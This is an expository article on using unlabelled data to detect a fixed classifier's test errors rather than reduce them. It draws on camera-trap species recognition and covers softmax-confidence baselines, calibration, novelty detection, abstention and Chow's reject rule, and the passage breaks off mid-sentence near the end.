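# Using unlabelled data to detect a model's test errors rather than to reduce them

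## Test error, unlabelled data and two things one can want from them

Unlabelled data are inputs without recorded correct answers, such as photographs without captions or scans without diagnoses. Machine-learning researchers usually collect them to reduce a model's errors. The same data can also help find a given model's errors without changing the model, which is a separate objective with its own methods and measures.

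A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. The correct category for an input is its label. Developers train a classifier by showing it many labelled inputs and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. After training, the measure that matters is the test error, which is the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Accuracy is one minus the test error. People usually measure test error by labelling a sample of new inputs and counting the classifier's mistakes.

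Ecologists, for example, photograph wild animals with camera traps, which are triggered by heat or motion, and use a classifier to name the animal in each picture. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, tested a system called DeepFaune-SSA, which finds the animal with a general-purpose detector, then passes the cropped picture to a classifier that chooses among 33 sub-Saharan species and groups. Its training set held 52,292 images, none of them from the projects in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that supplied the test photographs. On the 27,678 photographs whose labels matched one of its categories exactly, the system was right 90.1% of the time, which leaves a test error of 9.9%, or roughly 2,700 photographs. The mistakes clustered around certain pairs of animals. The system took 93 impala for common duiker, 90 spotted hyenas for jackals and 76 aardvarks for giant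 pangolins, often in infra-red pictures taken at night.

A single error rate doesn't show this sort of pattern, so practitioners add two figures for each category. Precision for "spotted hyena" is the share of the photographs the model labels as hyena that really show one. Recall is the share of the real hyena photographs that the model labels as hyena. A model that labels hyenas only in perfect daylight will have high precision and low recall. Fergus also tried two detectors that locate and name animals in a single pass. Both found no animal in about a quarter of the photographs, and one had poor recall for hyenas partly because it missed 847 hyena pictures this way. On test photographs from the same sources as its training data, DeepFaune-SSA reached a precision of 0.887 and a recall of 0.951. The precision figure is probably too low, because 854 of the 904 false positives were detections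 with no matching human annotation, and many of those were animals the annotators had not marked.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels seen in training and those encountered in use. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of test problems about such shifts, lists differences between camera traps in lighting, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how often each species appears. Models perform badly under these shifts, and how badly varies from trap to trap. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a general model for recognising organisms, at 546 camera traps without adapting it to any of them. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of the traps and lay between 50% and 80% at another 162. An ecologist who has just put up a camera has no labels from it, so they cannot directly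 measure how accurate the model is there. Jeon and colleagues list predicting this in advance as an open question.

### Self-training

The ecologist does have photographs. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 819,120 unlabelled camera-trap pictures from 3,215 further cameras to a labelled collection of 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras. Semi-supervised learning is learning from labelled and unlabelled data together, and its most familiar form is self-training.

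*Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop. Developers train a model on the labelled data, then run it on the unlabelled data and keep its guesses. These are called pseudo-labels because the next step treats them as if they were known labels. Developers retrain the model on both sets of data and use it to revise the guesses, repeating the loop until performance stops improving. In the camera-trap case, the hope is that easy pictures from a new site, such as a giraffe at noon, teach the model what the site looks like and so help it with the hard ones.

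Some pseudo-labels may be wrong. A common precaution is to keep only those to which the model assigns a high probability, but a model can be confidently wrong, and its confident mistakes still enter the training set as if they were correct. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes the result, confirmation bias: the network fits its own mistakes and its later outputs get worse. The filter does compute something like a suspicion score for every photograph, but self-training uses that score only to keep likely mistakes out of the next round of training.

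Researchers normally judge the use of unlabelled data by whether test error falls. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) describes the field as using a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one "to improve model performance". Sagawa and colleagues (2021) also scored their methods this way, on held-out labelled data from the settings where the model was to be used. Many methods did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data alone, and the only clear successes were on tumour slides and satellite images, not on camera-trap photos.

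Even real labels from the right camera don't guarantee better accuracy. When Jeon and colleagues retrained BioCLIP 2 in the simplest way on everything a camera had recorded so far and tested it on the following period, average accuracy over the 20 cameras they tabulate fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. A more careful method raised it to 82.2%, but more than one answer in six was still wrong.

### Finding the wrong answers instead

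Suppose a field team keeps DeepFaune-SSA as it is and asks which of the new photographs the model got wrong. This task is called error detection, which means identifying the individual inputs on which a given model is wrong. The result is a list of photographs, or a score for each one. A perfect list would leave the test error at 9.9%, since the model's answers haven't changed, but a person could then check about 2,700 photographs instead of 27,678. Precision and recall also apply here, with "wrong answer" as the category to find. Precision is the share of listed photographs that the model got wrong, and recall is the share of the model's errors that the list includes. Listing every photograph gives perfect recall and a precision of about 10%.

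Some uses depend on whether an individual prediction is correct. Fergus describes a project in Kenya, running since September 2026, in which a camera's elephant alert opens a valve on the water supply to a shared community well. An average error rate is of limited help in judging whether a particular alert is a mistake.

Fergus's results contain a simple example of mistakes that can be found without labels. Besides the 76 aardvarks misclassified as giant pangolins, 68 elands were misclassified as bongos. No photograph in the three test collections shows a giant pangolin or a bongo. A ranger who was sure that neither animal lived at the site could have rejected all of those answers without labelling a single picture. This knowledge comes from outside the photographs, and it would not help detect an impala mistaken for a duiker at a site that has both.

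The same comparison shows how much the two goals can differ in a working system. SpeciesNet, a classifier with worldwide coverage, returns a broader label such as "mammal" or "bovidae family" when it is uncertain. Fergus counted those labels as errors because they would not set off an alert for a particular species, and on that count SpeciesNet was right only 53.0% of the time. But it named a species in only 57% of the photographs, and 93.6% of those names were right. In a further 31.7% of the photographs, the broader label was correct. Most of the counted errors were therefore photographs that SpeciesNet had in effect flagged as uncertain. DeepFaune-SSA is still much better for sending alerts, and its 90.1% can't fairly be compared with the 93.6%, since SpeciesNet presumably named species in the easier photographs. But a buyer could not learn about this difference in behaviour from test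 error alone.

### How the second goal came to be stated

The distinction comes from several authors with somewhat different aims. Parts of it appear in work on statistics and in two research agendas on AI safety.

Work in statistics aimed to estimate how often a model errs. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, credit Donmez and colleagues with first posing this problem formally for unlabelled data. They trace to Dawid and Skene (1979) the intuition that if several judges reach their answers independently, how often they agree gives information about how often they are right. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, considered, among other cases, a model trained on past labelled examples and then applied to a new domain where only unlabelled ones are available. They showed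 that one can estimate the model's error rate in the new domain if one knows how common each category is there.

The simplest case takes a few lines. Let a classifier sort photographs into "animal" and "empty", and suppose that it errs equally often on both. Write *p* for the share of photographs that really contain an animal, *a* for the classifier's accuracy and *q* for the share that it calls empty. The photographs it calls empty are the empty ones it gets right and the animals it misses, so

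*q* = (1 − *p*)*a* + *p*(1 − *a*),

and solving for the accuracy gives

*a* = (*p* − *q*) / (2*p* − 1).

If 75% of the photographs in a new, unlabelled batch contain an animal and the classifier calls 30% of them empty, its accuracy is 0.45 / 0.5, or 90%. In a simulation with a true accuracy of 0.75, Donmez and colleagues estimated 0.663 from 100 unlabelled examples, 0.806 from 250 and 0.765 from 500. The method fails when *p* is exactly one half, because the classifier then calls half the photographs empty whatever its accuracy. A more serious problem for a camera trap in a new region is that one has to know *p* there, and the frequency of animals is one of the things that shift. Donmez and colleagues point to settings where *p* is known from outside records, such as the frequency of a disease.

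This method estimates the error rate, here 10%, but doesn't identify which photographs the model got wrong. Its inventors also aimed to reduce errors with it. When they have an ensemble, a group of models that answer the same input so that one can combine or compare their answers, they use the estimated error rates to combine the answers into a joint prediction. Steinhardt and Liang likewise propose training a model by minimising its estimated error.

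*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, separates the two goals more cleanly. Its section on distribution shift covers a model with plenty of labelled data in training and little or none in use. According to the agenda, the model should often perform well on the new data, and it should also be able to detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The agenda keeps these requirements apart because a system could meet the second even on data too unfamiliar for accurate answers, by reporting that its error is probably large. It may therefore be possible to detect error that can't be reduced, at least at the level of a whole batch of data.

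The other agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, came out the same year from Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. They ask for systems that detect when the training data leave a new input's label undetermined, and that consult a person only in those cases. They call this inductive ambiguity identification, a name taken from Soares and Fallenstein (2014), and regard the technical challenge as the same one that *Concrete Problems* describes. They illustrate it with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training pictures, all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to sort by brightness. They want a classifier that recognises that its training data include no Soviet tank under cloud and consults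 a person. A learner can also search a large unlabelled collection for an American tank in sunshine, and a single label for that picture rules out the brightness theory.

The framework they discuss at most length is "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, which MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presents as a game. Inputs arrive one at a time, each with some true probability of belonging to a category. For each input, the learner can either state a probability or declare the input ambiguous and see a label. If it states a probability that is off by more than a fixed tolerance, it loses the game. The aim is to never lose while rarely declaring ambiguity. A learner can do this by keeping every hypothesis that has fitted the labels so far and stating a probability only when they all agree to within the tolerance. This standard is far stricter than a low error rate because Taylor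 and colleagues have in mind settings where one mistake could be a catastrophe. However, efficient methods exist only for very simple sets of hypotheses, and the guarantee requires the set to contain a correct hypothesis from the start.

An ambiguous input also doesn't always lead to an error. If the training pictures contain only house cats and dogs, they leave open whether a lion counts as a cat, but a classifier that answers "cat" is still right. Errors on inputs that seem unambiguous are more worrying. If the correct hypothesis is missing from the set, the remaining ones can agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will then give that answer without asking for a label.

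## What error detection is and what it is not

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) give the field team's request an exact form in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*. A developer has trained a classifier *f* on a labelled set *D*. A batch *U* of unlabelled inputs then arrives, possibly from a different distribution. Let *W* be the set of inputs in *U* that *f* gets wrong. Error detection is the task of using *f*, *D* and *U* to choose a set *R* of suspects for which

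|*W* △ *R*|

is small. The triangle stands for the symmetric difference, meaning the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets, and the bars count them. An input in *W* but not in *R* is a missed error, and an input in *R* but not in *W* is a false alarm. The quantity to minimise is therefore the number of missed errors plus the number of false alarms.

A list of suspected errors is scored by adding the errors it misses to its false alarms, so a lower score is better. For DeepFaune-SSA's 27,678 test photographs, an empty list scores about 2,700 because it misses every error, while a list of every photograph scores about 25,000 because every correctly classified photograph is a false alarm. Adding a photograph to the list lowers the score by one if the model got it wrong and raises it by one otherwise, so a list beats the empty list only if more than half of its entries are real errors.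 This scoring suits some users badly. Suppose a list holds 4,000 photographs, 1,900 of them real errors. A ranger who works through it finds 70% of the mistakes after looking at a seventh of the test photographs, but the list scores 2,900 (800 missed errors and 2,100 false alarms), which is worse than the empty list. A team that minds missed errors more than false alarms should give missed errors more weight in the score.

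Error detection leaves *f* and *W* fixed, whereas error reduction would replace *f* with a classifier whose *W* is smaller. A detection method may train other models on *U*, as Chen and colleagues' method does, but the answers it checks are still those of *f*. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) calls the inputs that a model gets right its scope, and notes that a different network will probably have a different scope and so need a different ideal detector. If the field team retrains its classifier, some old mistakes will disappear and new ones will appear, so last month's list will be out of date.

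Keeping *f* fixed also matters for comparing detectors, because some detection methods change how the classifier learns, and each method then has its own set of errors to find. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method that makes the classifier worse may add mistakes that are easy to spot, which raises its detection score. They treat preventing errors and detecting the remaining ones as two tasks that both help avoid silent failures.

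### Suspicion scores and the simplest detector

Most detectors give each input a suspicion score *s*(*x*), and the user picks a threshold *t* and flags every input with *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. A lower threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Much of the literature calls this task failure prediction or misclassification detection, and uses a confidence score, which is the suspicion score with its sign reversed. Some definitions are narrower than Chen and colleagues'. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), for instance, defines the task only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data, which would exclude images from a newly installed camera.

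The simplest suspicion score comes from the classifier's own output. A neural network computes a raw score *z* for each category, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The network's answer is the category with the largest *p*. The suspicion score is one minus that probability, so a photograph labelled "hyena" with probability 0.55 is more suspect than one labelled with probability 0.97. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested this score on several tasks. The last column below gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, and would be 50% for guessing.

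| Task | Test error | Mean top probability on wrong answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.69% | 86% | 97% |
| Small photographs, 10 categories (CIFAR-10) | 4.96% | 80% | 93% |
| Small photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9% | 74% | 82% |

The digit classifier's probabilities are misleading if taken at face value. It gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, and it gave random noise 91%. But its right answers tended to get even higher probabilities, and that difference is enough for a detector to use.

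This baseline has proved hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with methods from four research fields on image sets that included camera-trap photographs, and no method from the literature beat it across a realistic range of conditions. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores on six medical data sets and found none that consistently outperformed it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still describes it as a strong baseline that more elaborate scores rarely beat. The baseline scores each input without using the rest of the batch, so a method that learns from all of *U* has to outperform it to justify the extra work.

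### Accuracy estimation

Chen and colleagues describe a second task besides error detection, called accuracy estimation. It uses the same *f*, *D* and *U* to produce a single number that should be close to the share of *U* that *f* gets right. The formula from Donmez and colleagues is an example.

A list of suspected errors implies an accuracy estimate, which is the share of inputs not on the list. Suppose *f* gets 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and a detector lists 100 photographs that *f* got right. The implied accuracy of 90% is correct even though the detector found none of the errors, because the 100 false alarms cancel out the 100 missed errors.

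Nothing similar can happen in the other direction. The sizes of *W* and *R* can't differ by more than the number of inputs that belong to only one of them:

| |*R*| − |*W*| | ≤ |*W* △ *R*|.

If missed errors and false alarms together make up 2% of the batch, the accuracy implied by the list of detected errors is off by at most two percentage points. A good list therefore always gives a good accuracy estimate, so detecting errors is harder than estimating accuracy. An estimate is still enough for some decisions, such as whether to use a classifier at a new site.

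### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) recommends work on calibration because the people who monitor a system need to know when to trust it and when to override it. But calibration alone may not help them decide whether to override a particular answer.

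Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting errors. A classifier that gives every answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't show which answers to check. Suppose another classifier gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong one 0.98. Any threshold between the two values separates its errors perfectly, even though it is very poorly calibrated, since none of the answers given 0.98 is correct.

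Bernhardt and colleagues make the same point with a simulation of two models that give identical answers. For each of 10,000 inputs, they draw a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is right with that probability. The first model uses this number as its confidence, so it is calibrated. The second compresses the same numbers into the range from 0.9 to 1. Both are right half the time, but the second has an average confidence of 0.95. A standard measure of miscalibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second. The AUROC is 0.82 for both, because compressing the numbers doesn't change their order.

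Even the calibrated model in this simulation ranks its errors imperfectly. Some answers with a 90% chance of being right are wrong, and a score based only on that chance cannot separate them from the other answers at 90%. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the best ranking as one that orders answers by their probability of being right, which is a weaker condition than putting every error above every correct answer.

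A ranking can depend on differences too small to matter for calibration. Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round very high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which creates ties between answers. For one large network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers and 85.9% with the usual 32-bit ones.

Temperature scaling, the best-known method for repairing calibration, divides all the raw scores by one constant before the softmax step. This can change which predictions look most suspect when there are more than two categories, so Bernhardt and colleagues' statement that it cannot affect error detection is strictly true only for two. For example, a photograph with probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and almost nothing is more suspect than one with 0.64, 0.18 and 0.18, because its top probability is lower. Dividing the raw scores by two changes the top probabilities to about 0.50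 and 0.49 respectively, which reverses the order.

Methods that improve calibration during training can do more damage to error detection. Zhu and colleagues tested five of them on CIFAR-10 with four networks, and the average AUROC fell in every case, though sometimes by less than the variation between runs. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards probabilities slightly below 1, lowered it from 90.8% to 81.9% on one network. They attribute the fall to such methods often correcting overconfidence simply by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can bring the confidence in right and wrong answers closer together. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general pessimism and argues that, with proper techniques, calibration can help detection in certain tasks. The two positions are compatible, since Zhu and colleagues' own training method improves both calibration and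 detection. It looks for network settings at which small changes to the network's internal numbers barely affect its answers.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a user can choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities. The user can take labelled images that the model did not train on and find the threshold that flags 20% of them, or that leaves at most 5% errors among the rest. In their tests this worked well on new images of the same kind, but the error rate began to exceed the chosen limit once they corrupted the images. After a distribution shift, then, old labels are unreliable for choosing a threshold, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

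### Novelty detection

A novelty detector identifies inputs that differ from the training data, a task researchers often call out-of-distribution detection. Models get some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar ones right, so unfamiliarity is a reasonable first guess at where the errors are but not a reliable way to find them.

A model can still make errors on familiar inputs. One network that Guérin and colleagues used made errors even on images it was trained on, misclassifying 127 of the 50,000. They also calculated how well a perfect novelty detector would detect errors. Its median recall was below 0.93, even when all the unfamiliar images showed new categories and the network was therefore wrong on every one. The errors the detector missed were all on familiar images.

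That figure depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains, and it would probably be much lower for a typical camera trap. Suppose 10 photographs in 1,000 show an animal outside the classifier's categories, and the classifier errs on 10% of the other 990. A perfect novelty detector would then find 10 of the classifier's 109 errors.

A model can still answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of two, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%. If an error detector flagged every brightened image, about four in five of its flags would be wrong. Whether an image is unfamiliar is also much less clear than whether the model classified it correctly, because nobody has defined how bright an image must be to count as unfamiliar.

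Hendrycks and Gimpel describe an even starker case with recorded speech. They trained a network to identify the speech sound in each short slice of a recording. It was wrong on 29.69% of slices, and on 30.43% when the recordings were distorted. An extra module, trained to recognise abnormal inputs, could tell recordings with background noise from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 95% and 100% depending on the noise. It would have been nearly useless for detecting errors, because the slices it flagged contained hardly more errors than the rest.

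Jaeger and colleagues complain that much research on novelty detection has the stated aim of finding a classifier's errors but measures something else. The usual test rewards a detector for accepting a familiar image even if the classifier mislabelled it. When the team scored the same methods on finding errors, specialised novelty scores did best on images from entirely different data sets, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier. On more ordinary changes, the softmax baseline usually beat them. *ShiftGuard* (2026) similarly reports that a score based on an image's distance from the training data had an AUROC for finding errors about 0.10 below that of the maximum probability.

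Novelty detection has uses of its own. *Ambiguity Detection*, a post on AI alignment, proposes training classifiers to reliably answer "I don't know" on inputs well outside their training set, by penalising them during training for the share of all possible inputs they assign to any known category. Such a classifier might be safer in unfamiliar settings. But this method changes the classifier, whereas error detection examines a fixed one.

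### Abstention

Abstention means declining to make a prediction for an input. Models often abstain on inputs flagged as likely errors, but abstention and error detection can each occur without the other. A classifier that declines to label a random tenth of photographs abstains without detecting errors, and its error rate on the rest stays the same on average. If the classifier labels every photograph and an ecologist relabels the flagged ones for next year's training set, the ecologist is using error detection without any abstention.

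The right response to a suspected error depends on what else is available. Zhu and colleagues mention a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors, or sounds an alarm, when its vision network is unsure about an obstacle. They also mention a diagnostic system that hands uncertain cases to a doctor. SpeciesNet falls back on a broader label. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a system that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a peer review, can send doubtful cases to manual review. By default it gives the most probable answer, even when the probabilities are 0.51 for machine-written and 0.48 for human-written, a difference too small to justify an accusation. With a threshold of 0.80, it classifies 79% of reviews automatically and is right on 94.7% of those.

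All of these responses have drawbacks, and false alarms add to them. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which operators stop paying attention because too many alarms are false. The number of flags worth raising depends on the staff available and on how much harm an unflagged error does, so it can't be determined from the detector's scores alone.

### A more accurate model or better flags

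Two hypothetical camera-trap classifiers choose among the same 33 categories. Model A is right on 90% of photographs, so it makes 100 errors in a batch of 1,000, and its flags carry no information about which answers are wrong. Model B is right on 85% and makes 150 errors in the same batch, but it flags exactly those 150.

If nobody will act on the flags, A is better. For example, when someone searches a personal photo collection, a few wrong results do little harm, and nobody will check them.

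If a person can check the flagged photographs, 150 checks remove all of B's errors. The same number of checks on A's photographs, chosen at random, finds about 15 errors and leaves 85. If a check costs *c* and an uncorrected error does harm *L*, using B costs 150*c* and using A without checks does 100*L* of harm. B is therefore better whenever *c* is less than two-thirds of *L*, a condition that medical diagnosis should meet easily. Checking all of A's photographs would cost 1,000*c*, which is always worse than checking the 150 that B flags. This calculation assumes that the checker is always right, but Bernhardt and colleagues cite evidence that a model's wrong predictions can mislead even experts.

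Sometimes nobody is available to check flagged answers, but the system can withhold them. B then gives 850 answers, all correct, while A gives 900 correct and 100 wrong. Suppose that, compared with no answer, a correct answer is worth *v* and a wrong one does harm *L*. A is then worth 900*v* − 100*L* and B is worth 850*v*, so B is better when *L* is more than half of *v*. This is probably true of an alert that opens a valve on a community's water supply, but may not be true of a caption in a photo album.

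Real flags are useful but imperfect, so the choice is usually closer. Jaeger and colleagues compared ConfidNet, an extra network that estimates how far to trust a classifier's answer, with a method that averages the classifier's probabilities over 50 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. ConfidNet was better at ranking errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the averaging method made the classifier more accurate. When they averaged the error rate among unflagged images over all possible thresholds, the averaging method had the lower average on both datasets, so choosing by ranking alone would have favoured the system that let more errors through.

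## Does knowing that an answer is wrong give the right answer?

Model B in the last example flags exactly the 150 photographs it gets wrong, so one might wonder why it isn't more accurate. One could argue that detecting errors amounts to reducing them. Learning that "hyena" is wrong rules out one category, so a working detector gives some information about the correct label. Anyone with that information can use it to give a better answer. By this argument, a good detector could be used to build a more accurate classifier.

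If flagged answers are wrong more often than unflagged ones, a flag gives information about the correct label, because it changes how probable each label is. But this information improves the answer only if it makes a different label the most probable one, and a flag can be very informative without doing that.

### Flipping the flagged answers

With two categories, there is only one other answer to give. Suppose a detector flags a set *R* with precision *p*, meaning that a share *p* of the flagged answers are wrong. Switching every answer in *R* corrects *p*|*R*| errors and creates (1 − *p*)|*R*| new ones, so the number of errors falls by

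*p*|*R*| − (1 − *p*)|*R*| = (2*p* − 1)|*R*|.

This is positive only if *p* is above one half.

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs into "animal" and "empty" and gets 50 wrong. A detector flags 100 photographs, including 30 of the errors, so its precision is 30%. Switching all the flagged answers would correct 30 and spoil 70, raising the total from 50 errors to 90. If a person who makes no mistakes checks and corrects the 100 flagged photographs instead, only 20 errors remain. Checking 100 randomly chosen photographs would leave about 45.

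In this example, a flagged answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, compared with 2.2% for an unflagged one and 5% overall. But a flagged answer still has a 70% chance of being right, so it remains the best guess.

With two categories, the argument that the two goals are the same holds under one measure. If every flagged answer is switched to the other category, the remaining wrong answers are the errors that the detector missed and the right answers that it flagged, which together make up *W* △ *R*. Chen and colleagues' score for a list of suspects is therefore also the number of errors left after switching the answers on the list. If a list has a lower score than the empty list, switching its answers gives a more accurate classifier.

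Switching only the most suspect answers can also reduce errors when switching every flagged answer would not. Suppose that eight of the ten most suspect photographs are errors. Switching those ten answers corrects eight and makes two wrong, so the total number of errors falls by six to 44. The other 90 flags contain 22 errors, a precision of 24%, and are useful only to someone who can check them. So a detector can sometimes improve a classifier, but the improvement may correct only a small share of the errors it has found.

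The threshold of one half also applies only if all errors are equally bad. Suppose the 100 flagged answers are all "healthy" on medical scans, and 30 of the patients are ill. Switching all 100 answers to "ill" avoids 30 missed illnesses but causes 70 false alarms. This raises the test error from 5% to 9%, but it is worthwhile if a missed illness does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm.

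### More than two categories

With *K* categories, rejecting one answer leaves *K* − 1 others. Chen and colleagues give a three-category example in which the classifier answers 0. A check model, a second model whose disagreement with the classifier counts as a sign of error, can disagree by answering either 1 or 2. The check model can therefore be right to disagree and still give the wrong answer. This is one reason it can be useful even when it is less accurate than the classifier.

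Suppose that someone replaces each flagged answer with one of the other categories, chosen at random. The original answer is right with probability 1 − *p*, and the replacement is right with probability *p*/(*K* − 1). The replacement is the better bet when

*p*/(*K* − 1) > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − 1/*K*.

With three categories, replacing each flagged answer with one of the other two at random increases the number of right answers only if the precision exceeds two-thirds. If the precision is 80%, 20 of 100 flagged answers are already right, and random replacement would make about 40 right. With the 33 categories of DeepFaune-SSA, the precision would have to exceed 97%.

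Random replacement is crude, and a lower precision can be enough if the errors follow a pattern. For instance, a ranger who knows that DeepFaune-SSA tends to mistake aardvarks for giant pangolins could change a flagged "giant pangolin" to "aardvark", but that knowledge doesn't come from the flag itself.

The figure 1 − 1/*K* is also an upper limit on how precise flags can be when the classifier is already as good as possible. Write *η*ₖ(*x*) for the true probability that an input *x* belongs to category *k*, given all the information available, and *m*(*x*) for the largest of these probabilities. A Bayes-optimal classifier always gives the most probable category, which makes its error the lowest that the information allows. As Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write, its chance of error on *x* is

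P(error | *x*) = 1 − *m*(*x*).

The *K* probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/*K*, and the chance of error is at most 1 − 1/*K* on every input. The expected precision of a flagged set is the average of these chances over its members, so no detector that uses the same information can have an expected precision above 1 − 1/*K*. Its actual precision on a small batch can be higher by luck.

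Suppose a photograph is so dark that ten species are equally likely, and the classifier answers "impala". A flag marking that answer as wrong has a 90% chance of being right, which is the limit for ten categories. But each alternative, such as "kudu", also has only a 10% chance of being right, so changing the answer gains nothing.

If the detector's precision is reliably above the limit, the classifier can be improved, because even replacing the flagged answers with other categories at random would help. Below the limit, whether it can be improved depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other categories. The limit assumes that the detector has no extra information. A detector that sees a second photograph of the same animal can exceed the limit, but a classifier given that photograph could also do better.

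### Chow's rule

Someone who knew the true probabilities could use them both to choose an answer and to decide when to decline. Chow (1957) treated the design of character-recognition systems as a problem of minimising expected risk, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 paper and describes it as accounting for both average performance and knowing when the classifier errs.

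Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs *c*. Giving the most probable category costs 1 − *m*(*x*) on average. The cheapest policy is therefore to

- give the category with the largest *η*ₖ(*x*) if *m*(*x*) > 1 − *c*, and
- decline if *m*(*x*) ≤ 1 − *c*.

This is Chow's rule, which *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states in a form that lets *c* vary between inputs. For example, a field team might set a higher cost for declining at night, when no ranger is awake to look at the photograph.

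With two categories and *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers "animal" when the probability of an animal is above 0.8, answers "empty" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that this does not require knowing the exact probability. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer, because both are above 0.8. A method can therefore learn which side of each threshold an input falls on without estimating the probability itself.

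The most probable answer never has a chance of error above the limit of 1 − 1/*K*, so declining is never worthwhile if the penalty for it is higher than that. With two categories the limit is one half, so Hellman and Raviv consider only thresholds of at least one half for *m*(*x*).

The two goals therefore have the same ideal solution. A team that knew every *η*ₖ(*x*) would know both the best answer and its chance of being wrong, so it would not need a separate detector. Its classifier would still make errors on inputs such as the dark photograph. The team could decline to answer those inputs, but it could not answer them more accurately.

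In practice, the team has only estimates of the probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, though in real problems they usually aren't. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. They suggest using several thresholds related to the categories, which could help if a classifier were, say, overconfident about hyenas but not about giraffes.

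### Where the goals part for imperfect models

Let *a*(*x*) be the true probability that an imperfect classifier's answer to *x* is right. Its chance of error has two parts:

1 − *a*(*x*) = [1 − *m*(*x*)] + [*m*(*x*) − *a*(*x*)].

No classifier with the same information can remove the part in the first bracket. The part in the second bracket comes from the model not giving the most probable answer, and a better classifier would remove it. Error reduction can therefore lower only the second bracket, whereas a detector should flag an input whenever the sum of the two is large.

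Suppose a classifier labels two photographs. The first shows a distant shape that is equally likely to be an impala or a duiker, and the classifier answers "impala". Its chance of error is 50%, which is unavoidable because no other answer is more likely to be right. The second clearly shows a spotted hyena, with a true probability of 98%, but the classifier answers "jackal", which has a probability of 1%. Its chance of error is 99%, and answering "spotted hyena" would avoid 97 of those percentage points. A good detector flags both photographs. More training might correct the second answer, but it cannot settle whether the shape in the first photograph is an impala.

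*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) derives a version of Chow's rule for models that output probabilities, using cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving the true category a low probability. The best rule for declining then depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A model's own probabilities are therefore not enough to decide when it should decline, because they do not show how large this divergence is.

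In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measure how far a real system falls short of perfect flags. They compare its accuracy on the inputs it answers with the accuracy it would have if it answered every input it gets right before any it gets wrong. A classifier with 90% overall accuracy would ideally answer 90% of inputs without a mistake. If it answers 95% of them, the ideal accuracy is 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%.

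They attribute the shortfall to several sources, including unavoidable noise, a classifier that falls short of the Bayes-optimal one, and a confidence score that puts answers in the wrong order. The ranking part is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs:

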